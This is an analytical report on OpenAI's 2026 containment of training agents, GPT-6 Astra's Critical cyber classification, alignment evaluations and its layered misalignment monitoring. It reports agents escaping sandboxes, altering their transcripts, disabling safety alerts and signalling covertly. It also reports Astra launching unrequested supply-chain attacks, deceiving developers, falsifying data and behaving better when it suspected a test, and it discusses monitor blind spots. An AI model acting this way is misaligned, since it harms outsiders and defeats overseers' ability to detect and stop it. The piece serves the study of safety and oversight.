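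Stored pages also help with training because they do not change between attempts. If a model does better on its tenth attempt at a task than on its first, the developer knows that the website has not become easier. But the model gets less practice with live websites, which can update prices while an agent is reading them, require a new login or go down halfway through an order. OpenAI can imitate some of these problems, but only those it thinks to include.

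An offline world may also create more of the impossible tasks that led agents to look for a way out, because an agent cannot solve a task as intended if it depends on a page that nobody stored. In May, agents could not reach files they needed, and September's task began with a search that returned nothing useful. Removing the internet makes it harder for a stuck agent to do damage, but may cause agents to get stuck more often. OpenAI therefore also needs to find broken tasks and teach models to report that they cannot finish.

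### OpenAI's models attack its barriers

OpenAI tested the new environment using teams of agents that ran on its models with the strongest cyber skills. It gave them isolated copies of its infrastructure, along with the code and configuration details. Their goals included reaching an outside server, crossing internal boundaries and exchanging information with agents they should not have been able to reach. This inside knowledge made the test stricter than one in which the agents had to discover everything themselves.

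The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to escape from virtual machines. They also found that separate agents could signal to each other through shared hardware. When OpenAI began monitoring this method, the agents switched to shared storage, according to 程. OpenAI fixed the problems it could, reported others to the software's makers and added checks for attempts to communicate. One serious flaw was in Brotli, a widely used compression program, so the tests also helped organisations outside OpenAI.

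The environment was never completely offline, because OpenAI kept some connections to services for measuring experiments, recording logs and checking identities. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* quotes the company's finding that its agents discovered vulnerabilities in "almost every one of these services", which gave them limited internet access. OpenAI then installed patches and tightened the restrictions.

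OpenAI's overall conclusion was more reassuring. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), the company wrote that the agents had found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding their activity from its monitors. A route may still have existed, but using it would have been difficult or would probably have set off an alarm. The barriers therefore still depended partly on the monitors, and an alarm helps only if a person or an automatic system stops the run in time, which the automatic stop had failed to do in September.

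Testing of this kind is much better evidence than a design document, because it shows what happens when capable agents attack the actual defences. It is weaker evidence that no flaws remain, because the next model may be better at finding them and the test depends on the agents reporting everything they discover. OpenAI has reserved computing power for continuous testing and uses the results in the safety cases that determine whether training can proceed. According to Diario TI, outside evaluators had not verified all the fixes when OpenAI announced the policy.

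### What isolation costs

OpenAI wrote in August that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays". The two-week pause and the 11 days in September delayed some of its training by about 25 days in total, and many projects were delayed longer while staff moved them to the new environment. The company also used a lot of computing power to attack its own barriers.

A more complete separation would be more burdensome. An OpenAI security engineer, writing anonymously on X in September, said people kept asking why the company did not simply disconnect its models. The engineer answered that training requires many different tools and resources, and that thousands of researchers build and change the environments. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that cutting data centres off from the internet would practically require moving research teams into them. He doubted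 that the safety benefits would justify this for a company acting alone (InfoCom).

OpenAI's policy avoids much of the inconvenience that Adler described, because researchers can still run and observe experiments remotely. Some connections remain to allow this, and the red-team agents found weaknesses in nearly all of them. OpenAI has accepted some risk of another escape so that its researchers can work normally.

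For training, this seems a reasonable trade-off. Models can learn most of what browsing teaches without affecting real websites, and the summer's incidents showed that an escape could harm outsiders. The case is weaker for tests that depend on live conditions, which may explain why OpenAI included only "most evaluation" in its policy. OpenAI has said that broader access could return once its safeguards improve enough, but it has not specified which improvements would be sufficient.

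### Where isolation protects less

OpenAI cannot apply the same policy to the finished product. Its agents, such as Dots, browse websites and operate applications for customers, and its own staff need agents that can reach company systems. An agent permitted to send an email or change a customer's records can cause harm without escaping.

In November, OpenAI warned against relying on sandboxing alone. Offline training also delays some evidence about how a model behaves on the live internet until OpenAI's staff first use the model under monitoring.

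Experiments after the July breach suggest that other safeguards, namely the instructions and supporting software from OpenAI's customer products, could reduce the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task in ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI describes these results as preliminary, and the size of the reduction may vary with the model and the task. If an agent attempted such an attack in one of every 100 sessions before a 100-fold reduction, it would still do so in about one of every 10,000 afterwards. A product with a million sessions a day would then see about 100 attempts daily.

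## August to September 2026: the first model classified as Critical

While OpenAI was rebuilding its barriers after the July breach, it was also testing GPT-6 Astra, a model that might be better at getting through them. By 6 August its staff had a few days of results and concluded that they could not rule out Critical ability in cybersecurity. OpenAI announced this the next day. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that OpenAI had not yet classified the model. On 1 September OpenAI classified Astra as Critical, its first model at that level, and began releasing it two days later.

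### Two ways to be Critical

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's makers) of every severity in many hardened critical systems and build working attacks that exploit them without human intervention. The second is to devise a new kind of attack on a hardened target and carry it out from start to finish, given only a general goal.

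OpenAI's explanation of its decision was close to the first condition. It wrote that, with the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws and develop attacks across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This is slightly weaker than the condition's "without human intervention", since a person could still step in occasionally.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains most of the evidence. OpenAI had retired CVE-Bench and its capture-the-flag puzzles, which it had used to assess High capability, because they were saturated. Several of the replacements compare Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model:

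| Test | Task | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Condition it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRE-Bench | Work out how 262 programs function without seeing their source code, in up to four attempts | 99.2% | 68.7% | First, indirectly |
| Sandbox Bench | Break into 22 pieces of software similar to those in OpenAI's own systems | 10 | 1 | First |
| FrontierCyber, run by Irregular | Find and use flaws in real software and hardware, in 226 challenges | 86 | 34 | First |
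| CyScenarioBench, run by Irregular | Carry out 10 long attacks | 9 at least once; 59% of attempts on average | 6 at least once; 27% of attempts on average | Second |

### A perfect score and its replacement

Astra's most quoted result was 100% on ExploitBench. This test contains 41 known flaws in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. For each flaw, the model receives the source code, a short description and the developers' fix, and tries to turn the flaw into a working attack. It gets full marks if any of its five attempts lets it run code of its choice.

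A model can fail often and still get a perfect score under these rules. With a 56% chance of success on each independent attempt, it would score 100% about half the time. ExploitBench also supplies the flaw, so it tests whether a model can build an attack but not whether it can find the flaw, and the first condition requires both.

OpenAI also suspected contamination, because the flaws were public and Astra might have learned about them in training. In one task, Astra failed to use the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used it to run its own code.

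OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ends. Astra ran code of its choice much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol on this set, and wrote far less text to do so. It could not have memorised these flaws, so the result is better evidence of skill than the perfect score, though 20 flaws in one program are a narrow sample. Astra also discovered two zero-days during the test and used them in its attacks. These discoveries are more direct evidence of whether Astra meets the first condition than either score is.

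### Attacks on a browser and an operating system

OpenAI's own security experts then gave Astra real targets in a laboratory. They supervised it for safety and checked its results, but could not offer ideas or steer its research. Astra received a goal, the target's source code, working copies of the software and common research tools. It also had web access and could use up to 64 sub-agents.

In 29 hours, Astra found several zero-days in a widely used browser and combined them into an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox. The experts then discovered that the copy they had supplied lacked some of the public version's protections, and asked Astra to adapt its attack. After another 12 hours, the attack worked against the public version too. Astra also took less than 12 hours to find unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and build an attack that gave an ordinary user full control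 of the machine. OpenAI reported the flaws to the software's makers and withheld the names of the products.

This is the strongest evidence for the first condition, because Astra had to discover the flaws and make the attacks work on software that people use. The experts intervened once, to send Astra back to the browser, but they gave no help with the method. A larger doubt is whether one browser and one operating system amount to "many" systems.

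Irregular's tests add evidence on more kinds of targets but weaken the claim about hardening. Astra found zero-days affecting browsers, mobile phones and cloud databases. One let a person without a login read and change data in a widely used database system. However, Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI and Irregular may have meant different things by "hardened", or given the model different amounts of time and help.

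The evidence firmly supports the narrower claim that Astra can find and exploit unknown flaws in some well-protected and widely used software with almost no human help. Whether this meets the first condition depends on how one reads "many" and "hardened", and OpenAI chose the more cautious reading.

There is less evidence for the second condition. On CyScenarioBench, Astra completed nine of ten long attacks at least once, whereas GPT-5.3-Codex had completed none in February. But the second condition also requires a novel strategy and a hardened target, and success in a closed test environment doesn't establish either. In Irregular's shorter challenges, Astra always succeeded at simulated network attacks, but its average success rate at evading detection was only 52%, and evasion matters much more on a defended network. OpenAI needed only one of the two conditions to be met, so the weaker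 evidence for the second did not affect the classification.

### Biology and AI research

OpenAI also treated Astra as High in biology and chemistry, again as a precaution. Four tests of laboratory knowledge contributed to that decision:

| Test | Mark for High | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
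| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed three of the four marks, but it passed the one for tacit knowledge only because OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers. Its true ability on those questions could be anywhere between its scores with and without credit for refusals. Training a model to refuse dangerous questions more often therefore makes such a test less informative, and OpenAI is considering retiring this one.

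OpenAI assessed the Critical level in biology with four tests of how well a model predicts the behavior of proteins and viruses. Astra and a version of it without refusal training both scored below the provisional cutoff on all four. OpenAI concedes that these cutoffs are hard to set. It based those for the three new tests on internal discussions and a survey of 14 outside experts.

OpenAI rated Astra below High in AI self-improvement. The model found the cause of 32 of 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, each of which had taken experienced researchers hours or days to solve. This was clearly better than GPT-5.6 Sol's result, but below the score OpenAI had chosen to indicate High.

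### What the classification changed in development

The framework's rule on halting development applies once a model is Critical, but most of the restrictions on Astra came before its formal classification. The two-week pause after the breach had covered some of Astra's training, and the pause announced on 7 August covered any other work with the model that did not meet the new security requirements. OpenAI kept some larger RL runs for future versions of Astra on hold longer. It restarted a large paused run on 28 August, after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and classified Astra as Critical on 1 September.

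The phrase "cannot rule out" therefore had the effect that the framework had assigned to the Critical label. By the time of the formal decision on 1 September, there was little left to stop except some smaller experimental runs that OpenAI was still holding back.

OpenAI applied several new rules to models based on Astra:

- It encrypted the checkpoints (saved copies of the model) and limited who could use them.
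- It ran the models in more isolated environments with less access to networks and tools.
- It monitored every use in which a model could operate tools, including training and evaluation, and set the monitors to alert staff who could stop the work.
- It required each model to pass alignment tests before employees could use it as a coding agent, and then restricted it to limited use for an initial period.

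### What users could and could not do

At release, OpenAI let users have Astra review code for security problems but blocked advanced work such as creating exploits (working attacks on a flaw), according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions first. OpenAI planned to extend that access to approved defenders through Daybreak Blue, one of its programmes for verified security professionals.

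Astra completed 2.4% of requests for a proof-of-concept exploit (which shows that a flaw is usable) with the standard safeguards and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For authorised exercises in attacking a system, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even Daybreak Blue had limits, and Astra fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work.

For approved users, protection against misuse depends mainly on OpenAI approving the right people and on keeping others out of their accounts. OpenAI plans for the threat of stolen accounts, and individual users of Daybreak Blue must turn on stronger account security. OpenAI also applies stricter refusals to any account its systems assess as higher risk.

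Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* reported OpenAI's warning that Astra's safeguards could slow or stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to cybersecurity. People using ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but a flagged task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI also acknowledged that the limits would prevent some businesses and public agencies from using Astra to find weaknesses in their own systems.

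### Does Astra refuse harmful requests?

A jailbreak is a prompt meant to get around a model's refusals. On OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI tested the models alone, without the classifiers and other protections used in its products.

The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI used AI attackers instructed to defeat its older models. To check that Astra hadn't merely learned to resist familiar attackers, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in training. The improvement is probably real, but the remaining 8.5% success rate matters when someone can keep trying. Someone who tried five such prompts, each with an independent 8.5% chance of working, would succeed at least once about 36% of the time.

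OpenAI therefore also attacked the complete system. Its automated search found new jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploits, and the company added protections against them. Four outside companies, which could see the stage at which the system blocked them, found no jailbreak that both got around the rules and left the model's abilities largely intact. This result is encouraging, but it covers only the attacks they had time to try.

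### Does Astra stay within its task?

Refusing a malicious user doesn't stop a model from doing damage on its own initiative. To measure that propensity, OpenAI used a range of tests:

| Test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automatic reviewer has rejected a command | Retrying a similar command or getting around the reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| The model meets a warning or access restriction at work | Looking for a way around it | 64% | 19% |
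| The model faces the hardest ExploitGym tasks, with decoy targets nearby | A serious attack on a decoy | 55.4% | 0% |
| The model does office tasks under the usual rules on asking for approval | An unwanted outcome, such as an unauthorised purchase | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| The model continues real coding tasks in a simulation | An action that a reasonable user would strongly object to | 0.135% | 0.063% |

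OpenAI introduced the decoy test in response to the July breach. The test placed a second copy of the answer in a service outside the task that the model could reach only by breaking in. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to break in during 56% of tests, according to OpenAI's post of 1 September. Astra never tried, even though it solved the assigned problem in only 1.3% of cases. OpenAI had penalised cheating during Astra's training but had not trained it on decoys of this kind, so the result is some evidence that the training generalised to a new situation.

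Six days after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to stress that finding no failures in these tests does not show that Astra will stay within every limit elsewhere. The test with warnings supports that caution, since in almost a fifth of those runs Astra detected a restriction and searched for another way to finish the job.

The coding simulation is closer to everyday use. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its employees' past work with Codex, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models continue it while another AI model simulated the tools. A monitor then rated the severity of any misconduct. It gave Astra 34 flags in the higher-severity group and GPT-5.6 Sol 73, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 30% to 69%, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

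Astra received about one flag for every 1,600 tasks. In one case, it changed a safety check so it could put unreviewed code into a live system, as the user had asked. In another, it took a secret login token from a running service and used it to read messages. It also received more flags than GPT-5.6 Sol for searching for credentials.

Two things complicate the comparison. Astra's reasoning suggested that it suspected a test in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, against 2.8% for its predecessor. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced such a suspicion, the reduction became slightly larger, at 57%. The second problem is harder to correct for, because OpenAI identified misconduct by judging the models' chains of thought, and *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the reduction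 could therefore be due to misconduct that the monitor missed.

### Why UK AISI found more attacks

On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A supply-chain attack reaches its victims through software they rely on, for instance when someone slips harmful code into a shared program. The Next Web put the rates of these unrequested attacks at 29.2% of runs for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off.

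On OpenAI's decoys Astra did much better than its predecessor, and here it did much worse. The two tests put the model in different situations:

| | OpenAI's decoy test | UK AISI's test |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The hardest problems in ExploitGym | Difficult cybersecurity tests that earlier attempts had failed |
| Forbidden target | Services planted beside the task | Open-source projects and their developers |
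| How the model could reach it | By breaking into a nearby service | Through an internet connection that seemed to be on by accident |
| Environment | Planted services that a model could really break into | Other AI models invented the result of every tool call |

UK AISI's test offered more choices. Astra wrote harmful code for a shared project, invented identities to deceive developers, and made honest contributions first to gain their trust. A model that has learned not to break into the systems that run a test may not show the same restraint toward the outside world. Skill may also explain part of the gap, since a more capable model will complete more of the attacks it starts.

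Explicit instructions greatly reduced misbehavior. In an earlier round, which OpenAI included in the system card, Astra misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs when the task description did not mention internet access, but in only 2 of 500 when UK AISI explicitly prohibited it (0.4%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 1.4%). A clear written limit is therefore an easy and effective safeguard, but people who give an agent a task rarely list everything it must leave alone. In OpenAI's decoy test, Astra avoided the forbidden services without being explicitly told to.

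Astra may have behaved worse because it thought its environment was simulated. It often considered that possibility, and sometimes spotted errors in the simulation. If it attacks only when it has correctly recognised a simulation, UK AISI's result would be much weaker evidence about real use. But UK AISI pointed out that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting against real targets. It had recently seen the danger itself, when Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during a UK AISI evaluation.

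A model may also behave better when it suspects it is being tested. Apollo Research had three days to study a nearly final version of Astra. In one simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. But Astra voiced suspicion that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of Apollo's samples, depending on how much it reasoned. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misconduct were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

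Together, these tests suggest that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at respecting limits it has encountered or can easily infer, but they don't show that it is safer in every setting. UK AISI's result is especially relevant to unsupervised cyber work, where an agent has the skill and a reason to look for outside targets.

### Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and classified it as past CB-1 but not CB-2. This roughly matches Astra's position in biology, where OpenAI found that Astra might help with known weapons but had not reached the level for novel ones. The two companies' cybersecurity labels are harder to compare. At the end of 2025, Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so a model with Astra's skills could have been Critical under OpenAI's policy without having any cyber classification under Anthropic's.

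According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold once described help for moderately resourced teams with expert support. Under version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, the model must be able to replace world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording, read literally, seems more demanding, because a model could help an expert team a great deal without being able to replace the best people in the field.

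Both companies sometimes classify a model by comparing it with another. In July, Anthropic based part of its assessment of Claude Opus 5 on the finding that it was no more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already assessed. GPT-6 Luna, a smaller relative of Astra, had scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for High in biology, so OpenAI did not test it for Critical. Such comparisons save time and are reasonable if the new model is weaker in every relevant skill. Comparing overall capability is less reliable, because a model can be weaker on average but stronger in the area that matters.

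Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it. A company can limit access because of a dangerous capability, doubts about its safeguards or a shortage of computing power, so a restricted release doesn't show how a model was classified.

### A release that alignment tests stopped

OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra on general release even though it had reached the company's highest capability level. On 28 September, Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope.

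The two decisions are consistent. A model's capability level determines how strong its safeguards must be, and the model's alignment is one of those safeguards. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection against unauthorised action, with monitoring as a second layer. If a model fails on alignment, the developer has a much weaker case for releasing it, even if it is no more capable than a model already on the market. A less capable model could fail for the same reason if its users gave it broad access.

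GPT-6.1 Astra also shows that good behaviour does not automatically pass from one version to the next. OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as its most aligned model less than a month earlier. A developer that relied on GPT-6 Astra's results to judge its successor would have missed the problem.

### OpenAI as judge of its own model

OpenAI wrote the thresholds, ran the most influential expert tests, and decided that its own safeguards were good enough. It published only a summary of the internal report that informed its decision about the safeguards.

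This conflict of interest did not lead to a lenient result on the capability level. OpenAI chose its most serious label, which came with delays and restrictions, although it could have argued for waiting because Irregular had not found a successful attack on a fully hardened target. The conflict matters more for the next decision, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, because that decision let OpenAI release the product.

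Outside testers examined Astra before its release, and OpenAI published some unwelcome findings from them. But the testers had little time, and UK AISI could not finish testing how easily Astra might evade monitoring during agentic work. The institute published its own account of the supply-chain attacks 25 days after the release.

Reports that OpenAI has disbanded its preparedness team strengthen the objection. A separate team can defend an unwelcome result more easily than staff who are also responsible for releasing the product. Testing may not have weakened, though, because the company could have moved the same people and duties into other teams. To judge the effect, outsiders would need to know who now runs the tests and whether those people can delay a release.

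## August to November 2026: layered monitoring of training, evaluation and use

A Critical model such as Astra needs safeguards during development. One of these, OpenAI's monitoring for misaligned behaviour, did not cover the evaluation in which the July breach began. The company announced a broader monitoring system on 18 August. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published on 29 October, describes how that system had developed. Four automated layers examine what agents do, and people respond to the most serious alerts.

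Each layer uses more computing power per case than the one before it. Most activity gets only a quick check, which leaves more of that power for cases that already look suspicious.

### The four layers

OpenAI numbers the layers from 0 to 3. Layer 0 consists of activation probes, which run at every token a model produces. OpenAI set them to catch as many cases as possible, even if that means many false alarms. This makes sense for a first layer, because later layers can filter out false alarms but don't receive the cases it misses.

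OpenAI is still studying whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. According to Diario TI, it therefore also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes did not flag.

Other developers had already used probes in a similar way to prevent misuse. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares systems from Anthropic and Google DeepMind in which probes screen the traffic and a language model reviews what they flag. Anthropic's system covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and held up well against red-teamers. Google DeepMind worked on cyberattacks, a harder problem, and found that known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method it tried. Neither company's work considered whether RL training could teach a model to evade the probes, which matters more when the model itself is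 the suspected threat.

Frontier RL runs and OpenAI's internal Codex traffic skip the probes and go straight to Layer 1, the second check. NDTV Profit, an Indian business news outlet, attributes this to the sensitivity of the probes. Sending everything to Layer 1 costs more, but it means that no case from these workloads is lost because the probes failed to flag it.

Layer 1 is an AI reviewer that reads the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use, with the same context the agent had when it acted. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. In frontier RL runs and internal Codex traffic, the reviewer runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to make room in its context window (the amount of text a model can consider at once). A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving towards checks no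 more than 30 minutes apart.

If the reviewer flags something, an investigative agent takes over in Layer 2. It can read transcripts from the monitored agent's whole run, reconstruct the order of events, and write and run its own code in an isolated environment. It can also look up the purpose of an evaluation, which matters because breaking into a server may be the assigned task in one test and a serious breach in another. OpenAI uses one investigator for security, which looks for cases that require intervention, and another for alignment, which looks for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger.

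Layer 3 compares the agent's transcript with other evidence, including network logs, automatic records from the computers involved and information about past incidents. This guards against incomplete or false transcripts. METR found that agents in the July breach had altered parts of some of their own transcripts, but altering a transcript does not change the network's record of a connection. OpenAI uses this layer for sensitive work such as evaluations, RL runs and internal Codex use. For other work, the security investigator in Layer 2 can alert people directly.

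### Who responds, and when

High-priority security alerts usually reach OpenAI's security and training teams within 15 minutes if paging is switched on. Staff then review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the problem. Some critical alerts can automatically pause the work while staff respond.

False alarms limit how widely OpenAI can use paging. Diario TI reports that only alerts from frontier training page staff at any hour. Alerts from other workloads page staff only during working hours, and OpenAI has switched paging off for internal Codex traffic. An evaluation alert raised at 6 p.m. on a Friday could go unseen for 63 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday, unless it was one that pauses the work automatically. OpenAI is developing an automatic pause for critical alerts that nobody dismisses within 30 minutes, which would make this delay much less dangerous.

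### What changed between August and October

The table compares the system as OpenAI described it on the two dates.

| | 18 August | 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Training and evaluations | All RL training and evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol | Every RL run and evaluation for models at least as capable as Astra |
| Other use inside the company | All use of Astra with tools | Every environment in which models at Astra's level or above use tools; all internal Codex traffic |
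| Less capable models | Not required below the level of GPT-5.6 Sol | Most workloads for models that OpenAI considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking |
| Alerts | OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern | High-priority alerts usually reach staff within 15 minutes, if paging is on |
| Pausing | Staff were expected to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a critical alert was false | Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically |

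By 18 November, OpenAI was monitoring its frontier models in most internal and external settings, including all internal deployments with tools. Coverage describes how much activity the monitors examine, but not how quickly anyone acts on the results. The monitors examine all internal Codex traffic, for example, but do not page anyone.

In August, OpenAI estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the inference it monitored, meaning the running of a model to produce output. If the agents in a training run needed 1,000 hours of processor time for their output, monitoring them would take about another 200. The percentage varied substantially between workloads. Monitoring is a smaller share of the computing power used in a whole training run, since adjusting the model requires computing power too. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*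 reports that a spokesperson said the figure reflects internal research, so it doesn't show how much computing power is needed to monitor customers' use.

### An example with invented numbers

OpenAI has not published detection rates for its layers, so this example uses invented ones. A developer's agents produce 1,000,000 trajectories, of which 20 are harmful. The trajectories go through three automated stages, and each stage passes on only those it flags. Each percentage applies to the trajectories that reach its stage.

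| Stage | Share of harmful cases kept | Harmful cases left | Share of harmless cases kept | Harmless cases left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 20 | – | 999,980 |
| First | 95% | 19 | 5% | about 50,000 |
| Second | 90% | about 17 | 2% | about 1,000 |
| Third | 90% | about 15 | 1% | about 10 |

Staff receive about 25 alerts, of which 15 are real. With only the first stage, they would receive about 50,000 alerts, and only one in roughly 2,600 would be real. The later stages make the alerts manageable, but each also discards some harmful cases. Together, the three stages catch 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90, or about 77%, of harmful cases and miss about 23%.

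Frontier RL runs and Codex traffic skip the first stage in OpenAI's system. Skipping it would raise the share of harmful cases caught to 81%. If the other rates stayed the same, false alerts would also rise from about 10 to about 200.

The calculation assumes that every harmful trajectory is equally likely to be caught. If five of the 20 came from a model that had learned to act without leaving any sign the stages can detect, all five would get through. If the stages performed as before on the other 15, the system would miss about 42% of the harmful cases. Staff would see about 12 real alerts instead of 15, and nothing in those alerts would reveal the problem.

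A shared blind spot also removes the protection that comes from repetition. If the chances of detection were independent, an agent that did harm three times in the original example would have only about a 1% chance of escaping detection all three times, but an agent in the blind spot would escape every time.

Layers that use different kinds of evidence are less likely to share a blind spot. An agent could leave its plan out of its reasoning but still make a suspicious connection that appears in the network logs. However, Layer 3 can compare those logs with the transcript only if an earlier layer has sent it the case. OpenAI therefore still needs ordinary security tools that check the network independently, like the one that detected an agent scanning the network in June.

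### What the random sample can reveal

In the example, the first stage clears about 950,000 trajectories, one of which is harmful. A random 5% sample of the cleared trajectories would contain about 47,500. If the later stages found one harmful trajectory in this sample, the developer could estimate that the first stage had missed about 20, because each sampled trajectory represents 20 cleared ones.

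The estimate is very uncertain when harmful cases are rare. A single missed case has only a one-in-20 chance of being in the sample. Even if the first stage had missed 58 cases, there would be a slightly more than 5% chance that the sample contained none of them. The developer therefore can't conclude from a sample without harmful cases that the first stage missed nothing, and needs to combine samples over a long period. The sample would also nearly double the number of trajectories going to the second stage.

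Sampling the trajectories that one stage clears can only reveal misses that a later stage detects. If both stages have the same blind spot, the later one will also classify the sampled case as harmless, and the estimate of misses will be too low. The developer can reduce this problem by planting known harmful cases in the traffic or by having people read some of the cleared trajectories.

### The July replay and the September escape

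OpenAI replayed the recorded behaviour of the agents in the July breach with the new monitors running. In the replay, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the intrusion at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given staff enough time to stop the agents.

Like the earlier replay test of the trajectory monitor, this replay provides little evidence about unfamiliar incidents or about agents that write less openly about their plans. It also doesn't show how many false alarms the same settings would produce in ordinary traffic, because even a monitor that flagged every agent would have passed. OpenAI ran the test itself, and Diario TI notes that nobody has published an independent validation.

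A replay also can't test how staff would have responded. On 27 June, staff traced suspicious activity to the same evaluation but let it continue. In October, evaluations still did not page staff outside working hours, so a weekend alert could go unread for more than 30 hours. An early alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had read it, understood it and stopped the test, or if an automatic pause had worked.

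The escape on 20 September is better evidence of detection because it was a live incident. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. After the automatic stop failed, there was confusion over whether to end the run, so most of the two and a half hours before someone cancelled it passed after the alert.

OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks and artificial transcripts, audits its current internal traffic and has red-teamers look for weaknesses. It found that monitors based on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those based on GPT-5.6 Terra or GPT-5.6 Luna, partly because it had optimised the monitoring instructions for Sol. Outside reviewers from METR and Redwood Research examined the system as it stood in July, before the expansion, and found weaknesses that could leave some activity unmonitored. OpenAI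 replied that it had fixed most of them and was still working on one.

### What the flags show about a model

Monitoring also produces data about how models behave. During RL, OpenAI tracks how often the monitors flag a model and uses the results to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* lists several reasons to interpret such data cautiously. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may appear only after long observation. Users and tasks also change, so a drop in flags may mean that the new model had easier work. Data from internal use reflects the habits of OpenAI's researchers, whose requests may differ from those of customers.

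Blocking a dangerous action prevents OpenAI from seeing what the agent would have done next. Blocking is usually worth this loss, but data from a well-protected system may provide little evidence of how the same model would behave without the protection.

Agents have sometimes interfered with monitoring. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags AI Misalignment As Agents Turned Off Safety Alerts* (2026) reported that agents on two internal coding tasks had weakened or turned off monitoring alerts, and that OpenAI did not yet have a satisfying explanation. OpenAI has since described an agent that disabled security alerts because it wrongly took an instruction not to send Slack messages to include monitoring notifications. An agent can therefore disable a safeguard because it misunderstands its instructions, without intending to hide anything.

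### How Control Room stops a job

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that keeps track of research jobs and can cut off their access to models. Infostart's *35 másodperc alatt állíthatja le az elszabaduló AI-t az OpenAI új rendszere* (2026) reproduces the announcement, in which OpenAI promised to halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. The system works in four steps:

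1. When a researcher starts a job, such as an RL run or an evaluation, the job registers with Control Room and receives its own ID. If it involves agents, it must also have an approved safety case.
2. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends this ID to the inference engine, which is the software that runs the model.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether the job still has permission to continue.
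4. If a monitor or a person has ordered the job to stop, Control Room refuses permission and the engine rejects the request. The refusal applies to every model and every engine that the job uses.

Raj (2026), in *Stopped in 35 secs*, explains why OpenAI put the check in the inference engine. Researchers write and change the code for their own experiments, so a stop button in that code might not work when needed. There are far fewer versions of the inference software, and OpenAI manages them more centrally. A job that has broken code or doesn't respond to a stop command still can't get more output from the model.

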